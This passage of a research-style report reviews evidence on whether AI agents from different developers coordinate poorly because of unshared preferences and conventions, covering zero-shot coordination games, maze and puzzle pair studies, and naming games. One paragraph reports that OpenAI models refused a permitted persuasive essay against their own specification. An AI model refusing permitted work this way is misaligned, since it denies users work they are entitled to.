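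The cosine similarity between the two lists is 0.97. With the variances from the earlier example, both models avoid the asteroid more than 99% of the time. But on the only difficult comparison, Model 1 chooses the fall in poverty 66% of the time and Model 2 chooses it 34% of the time. The stress test consists almost entirely of difficult comparisons, so its results could differ greatly even between models whose utilities are highly correlated.

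Other results fit this explanation. When Trhlik and colleagues changed the context, only 7% of comparisons involving world events such as nuclear war shifted significantly, compared with 24% of those involving human lives and 34% of those involving animals. In *How AI Systems Think About Education* (Autenrieth, 2026), GPT-5.1 chose between 144 descriptions of how an AI might teach. Its choices largely matched those of a panel of education experts where the experts agreed, and differed mainly where the experts were divided. The experts reached no consensus on any of the four items about emotions and the senses, and only 5.9% preferred an AI that gives emotional support directly, but GPT-5.1 consistently favoured emotional responsiveness. The study tested only one model, so another developer's model might take the same side.

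The evidence therefore supports the fourth premise well for contested judgements but only weakly for easy ones. These studies don't show how often a mixed team faces contested judgements, because none of them sampled ordinary joint work. Such judgements may be rare when agents fix a failing test but may arise in every paragraph when agents decide how cautious a medical leaflet should be.

### Rival causes

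The claim is that unshared preferences come from evaluators, but developers also use different pretraining data and written specifications. Zhang and colleagues name pretraining data, alignment data and specifications as possible sources of the priorities they found. Their study cannot separate these sources because finished models from different developers differ in all three at once.

The best evidence that pretraining contributes to value differences comes from Christian and colleagues, whose reward models kept different values after training on identical comparisons. Trhlik and colleagues also suspect that pretraining is why context changes a model's values, because they saw the effect in models from three countries and with two kinds of architecture. But developers had post-trained all five models, so post-training could also explain the effect.

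Comparing models that share a specification gives some idea of how much it determines their behavior. After removing near-duplicates, Zhang and colleagues found 26,295 requests on which OpenAI's models disagreed strongly with each other, and 20,790 on which Anthropic's did. Models with the same specification can clearly have different priorities. They can also share a standard that conflicts with part of their specification. All the OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, although their specification includes an instruction to present views from anywhere on the spectrum of opinion.

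Some apparent differences in values come from outside the model. Claude 4 Opus refused far more requests about biology than Claude 4 Sonnet, largely because Anthropic had placed a separate safety filter around Opus. To a partner, a refusal caused by the filter would look the same as one from the model, but changing the model's evaluator would not remove it.

Experiments that change the feedback show more clearly how evaluators affect a model. Mazeika and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on the choices of a simulated citizens' assembly, in which Llama 3.3 70B played citizens with profiles drawn from US census data. The fine-tuned model's agreement with the assembly's majority on unseen questions rose from 73.2% to 90.6%, so new labels can change a model's values while its pretraining stays the same. The experiment is better evidence about labels from a language model than about human raters,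 since no humans supplied the labels. The researchers also trained the model directly on questions about values, whereas a developer's judge mostly grades ordinary work.

*How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* comes closer to the claim, because its models took on another model's values from labels for ordinary tasks. However, those models were not trained on scores for their own answers. Kim and Choi used such scores and changed only the judge's preference, but they measured preferences between animals and found small shifts.

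## Why arbitrary conventions defeat unfamiliar partners

The claim's fifth premise is that unshared preferences harm coordination. Agents may fail to work together because they want different outcomes, for example when one considers the work finished and the other keeps sending it back. But agents that want the same outcome can also fail if they have different expectations about how to reach it.

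### Conflicts and conventions

Suppose that agents A and B must approve the same draft of a medical leaflet before anyone can publish it. A prefers a cautious draft with many warnings, and B prefers a short one. In each cell, the first number is A's payoff and the second is B's:

| | B approves the cautious draft | B approves the short draft |
|---|---|---|
| A approves the cautious draft | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |
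| A approves the short draft | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |

Now suppose that A sends B a date written in numbers, and both care only that B reads it correctly:

| | B reads the day first | B reads the month first |
|---|---|---|
| A writes the day first | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
| A writes the month first | 0, 0 | 3, 3 |

In the first game, at least one agent has to accept less than it wants, however well the two understand each other. In the second, they have nothing to disagree about, and one line of instructions agreed in advance would solve the problem. Without it, A may write "03/04" for 3 April and B may read it as 4 March. This could happen even if their values had fully converged.

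The philosopher David Lewis analysed problems of the second kind in *Convention* (1969). For Lewis, a convention is roughly a regular way of acting that people follow because they expect others to, although another would have worked as well if everyone had adopted it. Driving on a particular side of the road is a standard example.

A house style could come to work like a convention. For example, one developer's judge might prefer bug reports that start with the most serious problem, while another's prefers reports that build up to it. Either order is clear to a reader who knows to expect it. But an agent that expects the most serious problem first, and fixes only the first bug on its partner's list, might fix the least important one. It would be treating the order as information about severity, when the order came from a judge's taste.

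People often coordinate without an agreement. The economist Thomas Schelling explained this in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) with focal points, options that stand out to everyone involved. In his best-known example, two friends who have lost each other in New York must each guess where the other will go. A famous landmark is a better guess than an ordinary street corner, because each friend can expect the other to think of it. Preferences that models share, such as the preference for comparing time to a river, could also provide focal points.

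### How self-play produces private conventions

Much of the research on this problem uses agents trained by reinforcement learning to play cooperative games. Researchers usually train them by self-play, in which one system controls all the players and improves their strategies together. An agent trained this way meets only partners that share its habits. To test it with other partners, researchers use cross-play, which pairs agents from separate training runs. Zero-shot coordination aims for agents that do well in such pairings at the first meeting, with no prior agreement about the particular game. Developers may still agree beforehand on a general training method.

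*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the difficulty with a game in which two strangers each choose one of ten levers and win a point if they choose the same one. If the levers are all alike, the strangers match one time in ten. Suppose instead that one lever is worth only 0.9 points. Agents trained by self-play settle on one of the nine levers worth a full point, because that gives the highest score in training. Nothing distinguishes those nine, so separately trained agents match only one time in nine and win about 0.11 points on average. They never settle on the 0.9 lever, even though it is the only one that stands out.

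Hu and colleagues' method, other-play, changes the training objective. Let $\pi^1$ and $\pi^2$ be the two players' parts of a policy, $J$ the score they earn together, and $\Phi$ the set of relabellings that leave the game unchanged, such as swapping two identical levers. Other-play looks for the policy with the highest value of

$$\mathbb{E}_{\phi \sim \Phi}\; J(\pi^1, \phi(\pi^2))$$

This measure is the average score when the partner follows the same policy under randomly changed labels. A policy that always pulls one particular full-point lever scores only 1/9, because the relabelling makes the partner equally likely to pull any of the nine. A policy that pulls the 0.9 lever scores 0.9, because no other lever has that value and so relabelling does not affect it.

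The same problem appears in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see their partner's cards but not their own. They can give a limited number of hints, each identifying all of a partner's cards of one colour or number, and the best possible score is 25. Hu and colleagues trained twelve agents by self-play, varying the network design and the random seed. The agents averaged 23.97 when paired with themselves and 2.52 when paired with one another. They had developed private codes. In one pairing, an agent hinted a colour to mean "discard your first card", and its partner understood it as "play your second card". Other-play raised the score between different agents to 15.32, and to 22.07 when the agents also had to learn to predict which cards were playable.

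Twenty members of a board game club played one game with an other-play bot and one with a self-play bot from earlier work. They averaged 15.75 points with the other-play bot and 9.15 with the self-play bot. In cross-play with agents that differed from it only in their random seed, the self-play bot averaged 20.99. Agents from the same source can therefore play well together but poorly with an unfamiliar partner. We would expect the same pattern if each developer's models shared a private convention.

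Other-play still leaves some arbitrary choices. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, showed that the other-play objective can have several equally good solutions that are incompatible with one another. A tie-breaking rule solves the formal problem, but zero-shot coordination is supposed to avoid arbitrary tie-breaking.

### The Cat and Dog game

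*Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer et al., 2021) introduced a small game that makes the value of a convention easy to calculate. Alice sees either a cat or a dog, with equal probability, and Bob is behind a wall. Alice can turn on a light on Bob's side or leave it off, neither of which affects the score. She can also remove the wall, which loses the pair 5 points, or end the game, which earns them 1. If the game continues, Bob can guess the animal, which earns the pair 10 points if he is right and loses them 10 if he is wrong, or he can stop and take half a point.

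If Alice and Bob both take "light on" to mean the cat, they score 10 every time. They also score 10 if both take it to mean the dog. Removing the wall needs no convention and always gives $-5 + 10 = 5$. Let $p$ be the chance that they interpret the light the same way. If Bob always guesses on the signal, signalling is worth

$$10p - 10(1-p) = 20p - 10$$

This is more than 5 only when $p$ is above 75%. If there is no reason to expect one convention over the other, $p$ is 50% and signalling is worth nothing on average. If Bob guesses only 80% of the time and otherwise stops, $p$ has to be above about 81%. But once Alice has signalled, Bob gains by guessing whenever he is more than 52.5% sure of her meaning, so he may reasonably act on a signal that Alice should not have sent.

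Ten self-play agents, each from a separate training run, scored 10 in about half of their pairings and −10 in the rest. Off-belief learning avoids this gamble by having an agent interpret its partner's past actions as if the partner had chosen them at random, while assuming that both players will act sensibly from then on. In this game, the reasoning runs as follows:

1. If Alice had set the light at random, it would reveal nothing about the animal.
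2. Bob's guess would then be worth 0 on average, so he would stop for half a point.
3. Alice can therefore expect 0.5 from signalling, 1 from ending the game and 5 from removing the wall.
4. She removes the wall.

All the off-belief agents did this, so they scored 5 with themselves and with one another. The method leaves them with what Hu and colleagues call grounded information. In Hanabi, a hint that a card is green establishes that it is green, whoever gives the hint. The hint can also mean that the card is safe to play, but only if both players share that convention.

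Researchers can repeat the method in levels. In *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (2026), level-1 agents read past actions only for their literal content, while agents at each later level interpret them as the moves of an agent one level below. In Hanabi, level-1 agents averaged 20.92 when paired with themselves and 20.85 when paired with agents from separate runs. By level 4, these scores rose to 24.10 and 23.76. Separate runs reach nearly the same conventions because each run builds them in the same order from the same starting point. Level-4 agents also averaged 16.76 with a bot trained to imitate human players, compared with 8.55 for other-play agents.

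### Language models as Alice and Bob

Unlike these agents, language models can play a new game from a written description, without practice, so they might be able to reason their way to the safe choice. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues tested this on Cat and Dog and other small games in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026). They told the models that their partners would be independently produced and asked them to aim for a high score in cross-play.

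The researchers used two kinds of agent. A text agent plays one role and chooses each action when its turn comes. A code agent writes a program for both roles in advance, and the researchers then pair its code for one role with another code agent's code for the other role.

In one game between text agents, Gemini 3 Pro played Alice and GPT-5.2 played Bob. Gemini wrote that there was "no inherent reason to prefer one over the other", but claimed that "light on" usually maps to the first option, the cat. It also considered removing the wall, but decided that a possible 10 was better than a safe 5. GPT-5.2 reasoned that the "natural convention" was for the light to mean the dog, and guessed accordingly. It did not consider stopping for half a point.

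Pairs of text agents from different models mostly scored well below the 5 points they could have guaranteed themselves. In a later run with some newer models, the twelve pairings of different models averaged 2.9 points and the four pairings of a model with itself averaged 4.5. Each pairing played only five games, so this difference could easily be due to chance. Gemini 3.1 Pro always scored 5 as Alice, although its predecessor had relied on the light.

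Hayler and colleagues asked each model for the same move 100 times to see what it tends to do. Grok 4.1 Fast, Ministral 14B and Qwen3-Max-Thinking consistently turned on the light as Alice, whichever animal they saw. Bob can learn nothing from a light that is always on, even if he has the right convention. Two smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, made the best choices, removing the wall as Alice and stopping as Bob when they saw only a signal.

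### Results across nine games

Besides Cat and Dog, the researchers used eight other games:

- Ad hoc conventions is Cat and Dog over ten rounds, with levers for animals, so partners can build up a convention as they play. A harder version scrambles the signals.
- In Tiny Hanabi, the first player's move can reveal a hidden card. The original version has a single best strategy. In a symmetric version, two opposite codes work equally well and a safe move pays 8.
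- The brittle bridge collapses if both players stay on it too long, and the narrow tunnel lets only one player through at a time.
- The matrix game has players pick a row and a column, and permuted levers has them find a common lever although each sees the levers numbered differently.

The table shows how often two text agents failed badly when paired with themselves, and the average scores of programs written by five models. Scores are comparable only within a row:

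| Game | Failures, Grok 4.1 Fast | Failures, GPT-5.2 | Program with its own other half | Programs by the same model | Programs by different models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and Dog | 53% | 9% | 9.8 | 2.4 | −0.5 |
| Ad hoc conventions | 4% | 16% | 96.3 | 76.2 | 25.5 |
| Ad hoc, scrambled signals | 8% | 14% | 73.4 | 54.8 | 51.2 |
| Tiny Hanabi | 23% | 10% | 9.5 | 7.4 | 6.5 |
| Tiny Hanabi, symmetric | 21% | 20% | 9.9 | 9.5 | 9.5 |
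| Brittle bridge | 14% | 10% | −184.6 | −86.3 | −146.9 |
| Narrow tunnel | 0% | 2% | −11.5 | −24.2 | −21.8 |
| Matrix game | 34% | 22% | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Permuted levers | 2% | 2% | 4.6 | 6.1 | 5.5 |

The text agents were reliable only in the narrow tunnel and with the permuted levers. Programs usually did worse with an unfamiliar partner than with their own counterpart. In the tunnel, for example, Claude Opus 4.5 had the player heading right give way, while GPT-5.2 gave that player priority. When the two models are paired, both players wait or both try to enter at once, depending on which model plays which side.

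Conventions do not explain every failure. Programs by Claude and DeepSeek often let the brittle bridge collapse even when they played with their own other half, so the models had not solved the problem.

Mismatched conventions also caused failures in a reduced version of Hanabi with three colours and three numbers. Experienced human players often follow the principle that every card a hint touches will eventually be useful. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro hinted "1" to point out a playable card, but the hint also touched a duplicate of a card already on the table. GPT-5.2 assumed its partner was following this principle, played the duplicate and lost the game.

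### More reasoning and newer models

Longer reasoning did not reliably help. GPT-5 mini's average score in Cat and Dog fell from 3.23 at low reasoning effort to 0.86 at high effort. Hayler and colleagues found that smaller models were more likely to imagine a convention that nobody had agreed on when they reasoned longer. The researchers report the same tendency in Grok 4.1 Fast, but its scores of 1.20, −0.75 and 0.41 at low, medium and high effort each have a standard error of about 1, so they show no clear trend.

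Among newer models, more effort did make Alice remove the wall more often:

| Model | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0% | 13% | 74% |
| Grok 4.5 | 26% | 46% | 49% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 6% | 11% |

The older GPT-5.2 removed the wall about 75% of the time. OpenAI's later model was much worse at this despite being generally more capable, so we cannot assume that coordination failures will disappear as models improve.

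### When the meaning of words helps

A description of a game in words contains focal points that the bare rules do not. In the symmetric version of Tiny Hanabi, the first player holds card 1 or card 2 and can signal with A or C. Code agents from different models generally used A for 1 and C for 2, and averaged 9.5. Traditional methods for zero-shot coordination ignore labels, so they would choose the safe option, which scores 8.

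Text agents also did well at a game called Hint-Guess, in which one player shows a card to help the other identify a target. Sometimes no available card matches the target, so the hint has to work by implication. Text agents chose the hint that a person would choose in every trial of three types of problem and in 94% of trials of the hardest type. Overall, they performed comparably to human players. Code agents did poorly because they sorted the cards and matched them by position, and another agent was unlikely to do this the same way.

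Words can also create a second focal point that conflicts with the first. In the original Tiny Hanabi, the best strategy uses A for card 2 and C for card 1, which goes against alphabetical order. Some programs followed the payoffs and others followed the alphabet, and pairs from different models averaged only 6.5. In another game, one lever paid slightly more than the rest and another had a big red arrow pointing at it. Claude Opus 4.5 chose the arrow in all six runs, whereas Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the higher payoff. This looks like an idiosyncratic preference in the report's sense, and it stops two agents from coordinating even though they have the same goal.

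Changing the words without changing the payoffs also altered what models did in Cat and Dog. When the signals became a red and a blue light, GPT models removed the wall more often, while Qwen3-14B and OLMo did so less often. A convention based on alphabetical order can reverse when translated into German, since "cat" comes before "dog" but *Hund* comes before *Katze*.

### Clashes within one model

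If each model had its own stable convention, copies of one model would understand each other and clash only with outsiders. The code agents' scores in Cat and Dog fit this pattern for some models but not for others:

| Model | Own other half | Another program by the same model | Programs by other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 10.0 | 10.0 | −1.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.6 | 9.5 | −3.0 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 10.0 | 3.3 | 0.7 |
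| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.0 | −3.3 | 0.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9.2 | −7.5 | 1.2 |

Gemini and GPT-5.2 each behaved as though its own programs shared conventions. Claude's programs, however, coordinated worse with one another than with other models' programs. Each figure in the third column comes from only three pairings, so the result for any one model is uncertain. On average, though, replacing a program's own other half with another program by the same model lowered the score about 72% as much as replacing it with a different model's program.

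The programs often disagreed about how to order the options. Many listed the cat before the dog and "on" before "off", so they turned the light on to mean the cat. Others treated "off" and "on" as the binary digits 0 and 1, so they turned it on to mean the dog. A single model could choose either method on different attempts.

The ten-round game gives more support to house conventions, because only about 28% of the drop appeared within a model and the rest came from pairing different models. Hayler and colleagues describe three models' most common strategies. Grok matched signals to levers in the order the prompt listed them, and Gemini sorted both lists alphabetically. DeepSeek revealed the first lever, then used its signals to show whether the correct lever had changed. Each strategy works when both partners use it, but no two of the three are compatible.

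Experiments with text agents gave more direct evidence against a stable convention. The researchers told each agent that its partner in Cat and Dog was an identical instance of the same model. Signalling would then have made sense for any model that always interpreted the light the same way. GPT-5.2 removed the wall about 5% of the time, down from about 75%, and otherwise turned on the light whichever animal it saw. Qwen3-14B and OLMo removed the wall only about half the time when they saw a dog, down from more than 95%.

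GPT-5.2 apparently expected its copy to understand its code, but it didn't have a consistent one. It may have been choosing a meaning to suit whichever animal was in front of it. Two agents with the same training can therefore be equally sure that a convention is natural and still clash. This makes a failure in a mixed team weaker evidence of a difference between developers' training, because a team of identical models might fail in the same way.

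Hayler and colleagues tested finished models and did not vary their training, so their study cannot show whether evaluators contributed to these conventions. Training against a single judge resembles self-play in that the policy's outputs have to suit only one reader. But the judge usually stays fixed, whereas in self-play both sides adapt to each other. Habits such as alphabetical ordering could also come from pretraining. Hayler and colleagues think developers may already train models to work with copies of themselves as subagents. That would be closer to self-play and a more obvious source of private conventions.

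### A shared rule against arbitrary conventions

Other-play and off-belief learning work only if developers agree to use them in training. For language models, Hayler and colleagues propose a simpler agreement, in which every developer adds a short text called a coordination-friendly definition to its agents' instructions. Their version tells an agent to avoid any action that relies on a signal "that could be replaced by a different, equivalent convention", or on a division of roles that the players could just as well reverse.

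In Cat and Dog, this rule was enough to make text agents remove the wall. All 16 pairings of Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.2 scored 5 in every game. Replacing the rule with worked examples of good coordination in other games raised the average score for the same pairings only from 3.3 to 4.3. When models played with themselves, the rule reduced failures in six of the nine games for Grok 4.1 Fast and in five for GPT-5.2.

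The rule helped code agents less. In Cat and Dog, pairs of programs from different models improved from −0.5 to 4.5, and the rule led programs to agree on the lever with the higher reward instead of the one with the arrow. But it did not consistently narrow the gap between self-play and cross-play in the other games. In the symmetric Tiny Hanabi, it lowered the score between different models from 9.5 to 7.1, because it discouraged a convention that most of them already shared.

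This excessive caution lowered scores most in the ten-round game. Without the rule, Grok 4.1 Fast averaged 95.8 points with itself and GPT-5.2 averaged 82.7. With the rule, both revealed the correct lever in every round and scored exactly 50. The rule eliminated failures here, but the researchers counted a game as a failure only if it scored 49.5 or less, so always playing safe could never fail. On the brittle bridge, the rule raised Grok's failure rate from 14% to 30%, as each player waited for the other to step on first. Its average score still improved, because a long wait lowers the score much less than a collapse does.

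Hayler and colleagues consider too much caution better than relying on conventions that may fail catastrophically. Whether it is better depends on the stakes and on how often partners meet. Erring toward caution makes sense in a single game of Cat and Dog, but not when partners have ten rounds to learn each other's signals. Off-belief learning would have a similar weakness, because it disregards any convention the partners have established during play.

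The researchers also had a program search for a better rule by repeatedly modifying candidates and testing them on two of the games. The winning rule tells agents to avoid actions "that are good only if a partner infers one specific unstated rationale". It is about a third as long as the hand-written rule and worked better for Grok 4.1 Fast as a text agent, with modest gains when different models' programs played together. Neither rule improved scores in the reduced Hanabi.

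A shared rule is also a kind of convention, since it helps only if developers adopt it together. Developers need to agree on less than if they had to settle the meaning of every signal, but the rule earns fewer points than a specific agreement would. If Alice could send Bob one sentence before the game, they could score 10 every time. Agents that work together on practical tasks can usually settle conventions by exchanging messages, which these games deliberately prohibit.

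## Whether mixed teams fail because of their training

Two studies tested coordination by giving each of two agents half of the information needed to solve a puzzle and letting them talk. Most pairs did worse than a single agent with all the information, even when both agents were copies of one model. Differences in training can't explain why pairs of copies did worse, but they might add to the loss when the agents come from different developers.

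### Mazes with half the map

In *The Collaboration Gap*, Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) tested 32 models on six-by-six mazes. Each agent received a map with about half of the cells hidden, and the two maps together showed the whole maze. The agents had to agree on every move but could describe the maze however they liked. GPT-4.1 then extracted the agreed route from the conversation, and the researchers checked it under many possible coordinate systems so that pairs were not penalized for using an unusual one.

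If the shortest route has $a$ steps and the agents finish $b$ steps from the goal, their score is $(a-b)/a$, so a pair that ends two steps short on an eight-step route scores 0.75. Nearly every model scored lower working with a copy of itself than working alone.

Davidson and colleagues also paired different models. A pair with one weak member may do badly for that reason alone, so a fair comparison has to give each model equal weight in the mixed pairs and the same-model pairs. Each row of this table does so for four models, averaging over which agent spoke first:

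| Models | Two copies of one model | Different models, same developer | Different developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash and Flash-Lite, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| Grok 3 and Grok 3 mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| Grok 3 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 | 0.67 | – | 0.74 |

In the first two rows, pairs from different developers did somewhat worse than copies of one model, and different models from one developer did best. In the third row, pairs from different developers did better than copies. Much of that advantage comes from Claude Sonnet 4's low score of 0.48 when paired with itself. Its copies sometimes split up to explore the maze separately, and the grading could not handle this. Without Claude, the averages are 0.74 for copies and 0.75 for mixed pairs.

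The first two rows are therefore some evidence that models work better with others from the same developer. But both rows include the same two OpenAI models, and the differences are small compared with the noise. For example, when GPT-4.1 opens the conversation with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the study lists a score of 0.56 in one set of results and 0.63 in another.

Disagreements arose in about half of the conversations that Davidson and colleagues analysed. After allowing for the models' strength and developer, the odds of a disagreement were 40% lower when both agents were the same model, which would reduce a 50% chance to 37.5%. Having the same developer had no statistically clear effect of its own. When agents did disagree, copies of one model were about as likely as other pairs to be arguing over strategy or terminology.

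The study's clearest example of clashing conventions involves two copies of Grok 3. One gave coordinates as row and column, and the other read them as column and row. The start and the goal were at (1,1) and (5,5), which are the same in either order, so neither agent noticed. Hayler and colleagues found similar clashes between programs written by the same model.

Speaking order sometimes mattered as much as the choice of partner, and the agents quickly adopted each other's conventions, including bad ones. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1 mini scored 0.77 together when o3 spoke first and 0.62 when GPT-4.1 mini did. When o3 spoke first, it laid out a coordinate system, shared its map and asked for the missing cells, but when it spoke second, it partly copied its partner's vaguer style. In another test, having o3 write only the first message before a weaker model took over still greatly improved the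 result.

### The cost of working in pairs

Mazes might be unusually hard to discuss, so in *The Collaboration Tax*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models from seven providers on 32 kinds of puzzle. Spatial puzzles involved finding paths, relational puzzles involved questions about networks or family trees, and constraint puzzles included making schedules and seating plans. The researchers define the collaboration tax as a model's average score when it works alone with the whole problem, minus the score when two copies of the model work together, each with half of the problem.

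They also gave a single agent both halves without merging them first. This tests whether combining the two partial views is hard in itself. The averages over all 11 models were as follows:

| Type of task | One agent, whole problem | One agent, both halves | Two copies, half each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| Relational | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| Constraint | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.74 |

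A single agent's score fell only a little when it had to combine the halves. Between 80% and 86% of the loss appeared only when two agents had to combine them through conversation. On average, pairs scored 28% lower than single agents. The weakest models lost about half their solo score, and the strongest lost much less. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro did slightly better in pairs on constraint tasks.

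The evidence on mixed pairs is much thinner. Sun and colleagues paired one weak model, GPT-4.1 nano, with each of three strong ones:

| Strong partner | Nano with itself | Strong model with itself | Midpoint | Mixed pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.35 | 0.87 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| GPT-5 | 0.35 | 0.93 | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.72 |

Every mixed pair scored below two copies of its stronger member but above the midpoint. GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 nano, the only mixed pair from one developer, gained the least over their midpoint, 0.09, compared with 0.12 for the pair with Claude and 0.15 for the pair with DeepSeek. They should have gained the most if agents from the same developer had an advantage together. But GPT-5 had little room to improve, and Sun and colleagues note that one same-developer pair is too few to detect an effect. They also didn't pair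 two strong models from different developers, which would test the claim better because a weak agent couldn't explain a failure.

### Four places where conversations fail

Sun and colleagues grouped descriptions of 700 failed conversations and identified four things that successful pairs tend to do:

1. **Grounding:** Agents base their claims on something that one of them can see. In a street-map puzzle, a Claude Sonnet 4.5 agent misread its own map by swapping rows and columns, and so reported walls that did not exist. Its partner, another copy of Claude, never challenged them.
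2. **Querying:** Agents ask each other for specific facts. Two copies of GPT-4o mini spent seven turns announcing clues to a logic puzzle without asking for any, and got one of twelve cells right.
3. **Integration:** Agents write down what both views imply before they decide. Two copies of DeepSeek V4 Pro agreed on one step through a maze and then declared it finished.
4. **Re-derivation:** The agent that receives a proposed answer works through it again. In another maze, a DeepSeek agent drew a combined map with a wall at (3,4), proposed a route through that cell and ended the task before its partner could check.

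About two thirds of failed conversations lacked at least two of these behaviours. A language model assigned the labels, which agreed moderately to substantially with the majority view of four experts on a sample of 100.

All four examples come from same-model pairs, but the same behaviours separated success from failure in mixed pairs. A statistical model fitted only to same-model conversations explained 41% of the variation in mixed pairs' losses, compared with about 48% for same-model pairs on tasks it had not seen. Mixed pairs therefore seem to fail largely for the same reasons as same-model pairs. However, they asked each other more questions on spatial and relational tasks, which worked in their favour.

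### Conventions that emerge in groups

Each pair in these studies met for a single task. Agents that meet repeatedly might develop their own conventions. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) studied this with the naming game, in which two randomly chosen agents each pick a name and gain points if the names match. The groups usually had 24 agents, all built on the same model. Agents chose from ten names, each a single letter of the alphabet, and remembered only their last five meetings.

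A match earned 100 points and a mismatch lost 50, so an agent whose chance of matching is $p$ can expect

$$100p - 50(1-p) = 150p - 50$$

points per meeting. Agents that pick from ten letters at random match 10% of the time and lose 35 points on average. Three of the four models tested reached a shared name within about 15 rounds, after which their agents could expect 100 points. Llama 2 took longer. A convention that causes failures at a first meeting may therefore cause none after a short period of practice.

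The winning letter was not purely random, because each model's groups favoured some letters, and the favourites differed between models. Sometimes this bias appeared only after agents interacted. With just the letters Q and M, Llama 3.1 agents initially chose M 50.8% of the time, which is not statistically different from an even split. But after two failed meetings, an agent that had played M and then Q chose M next 84.8% of the time, while one that had played Q and then M chose Q next only 45.1% of the time. By the third meeting, agents overall favoured M, and successful meetings then reinforced the preference.

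Testing agents one at a time would miss a bias like this. If two developers each ran a large group of their own agents, the groups could settle on different conventions and clash when they first interacted. Evaluator feedback need not be the cause, however, because Ashery and colleagues report that their results also hold for models without fine-tuning. *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?* (2026) offers another explanation, using naming games to examine how a group can drift to a consensus by chance even when none of its agents favours a name beforehand.

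Groups can also change their conventions. Ashery and colleagues added agents that always used a rival name and measured how many it took to convert everyone else. These agents had to make up between 2% and 67% of the group, depending on the model and the name. A few agents that never change a habit could therefore spread it widely in some groups but have little effect in others.

Ashery and colleagues left mixed populations to later work, and *Indirect tipping* (2026) again used groups built on a single model. *Who Is the Influencer?* (2026) ran naming games with mixed groups from seven model families and found that the groups adopted the stronger model's convention. The paper attributes this to models repeating whichever name is most common in their memory, which larger models do more consistently. Mixed groups may therefore coordinate well, but by adopting one model's convention.

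### Reviewers with different standards

A maze has correct solutions and a naming game has a clear winner, so neither leaves much room for disagreement about what counts as good work. Review does. As an illustration, suppose a reviewer accepts each attempt independently with probability $p$. The expected number of attempts is

$$p + 2(1-p)p + 3(1-p)^2p + \dots = \frac{1}{p}$$

A writer needs about 111 attempts to get 100 documents past a reviewer that shares its standards and accepts 90% of attempts. It needs about 167 if the reviewer has different standards and accepts 60%.

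Real attempts are rarely independent. If the reviewer explains its first rejection and the writer's later attempts then pass 90% of the time, the average is only $1 + 0.4/0.9 \approx 1.4$ attempts. If the reviewer objects to a habit that the writer cannot drop, the exchange may never end. The number of extra attempts caused by unshared standards therefore depends heavily on whether the reviewer can state its standard and the writer can follow it.

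More rejections may also be worth paying for. Suppose that a writer and a reviewer each miss 20% of errors. If they miss errors independently, 4% get past both. If their misses have a correlation of $\rho$, the share is

$$0.2^2 + \rho \times 0.2 \times 0.8$$

which is 12% when $\rho = 0.5$ and 20% when both agents always miss the same errors. Language models share many errors, so the higher figures may be more realistic for a reviewer with the writer's tastes. In one of Davidson and colleagues' mazes, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly objected to a move by Grok 3 mini. Grok compared their maps again and Gemini accepted the correction. Disagreements between models can therefore prompt a useful check.

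Sun and colleagues suggest that in code review, re-derivation means the reviewer works through the reasoning again instead of trusting a confident description. This would help prevent careless approval, but it would help less with errors that both agents would make even when working carefully.

Negotiation is a less direct test of the claim. As Davidson and colleagues point out, negotiators often have reasons to withhold information or deceive each other. Two agents might therefore fail to reach a deal because their interests conflict, even if they have identical tastes.

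### Rival explanations

An agent may also fail because it lacks information. In both puzzle studies, a solo agent saw all the facts, while each agent in a pair had to get half of them from its partner. The control with both halves shows that the facts were enough to solve the puzzle, but not that paired agents shared them. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) warns that many comparisons of agent teams change both how the agents coordinate and what they know. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov kept the model, tools and prompt template fixed while testing five ways of organising a team on 100 prediction-market questions. No difference between any two arrangements remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

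Mixed teams may also fail because agents reason poorly about their partners. An agent that does not consider what its partner can see has little reason to define its coordinates or ask a question. Davidson and colleagues scored how well agents shared their maps and agreed on the start and goal. Across 53 pairings, this score correlated with success at 0.69. The analysis is observational, but o3's effect as an opening speaker is consistent with the result.

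Training could cause this weakness even if no particular evaluator's tastes are responsible. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) reviews a study in which models that lacked a required detail tended to invent a plausible one instead of asking for it. The study attributes this to next-token prediction, the objective of pretraining. If this is right, the failure to ask questions starts before any evaluator scores the model.

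Poor task descriptions can mislead identical and mixed teams alike. Davidson and colleagues told agents that the game was timed and urged them to hurry, which may have discouraged careful preparation. They also acknowledge that their instructions left room for Claude's decision to split up. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov cite an analysis of more than 1,600 records of multi-agent runs, in which 79% of failures came from specification and coordination problems rather than from the models' limits. That figure combines unclear instructions with breakdowns between agents, so we can infer little from it about how often unshared preferences were responsible.

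### Whether a common protocol is enough

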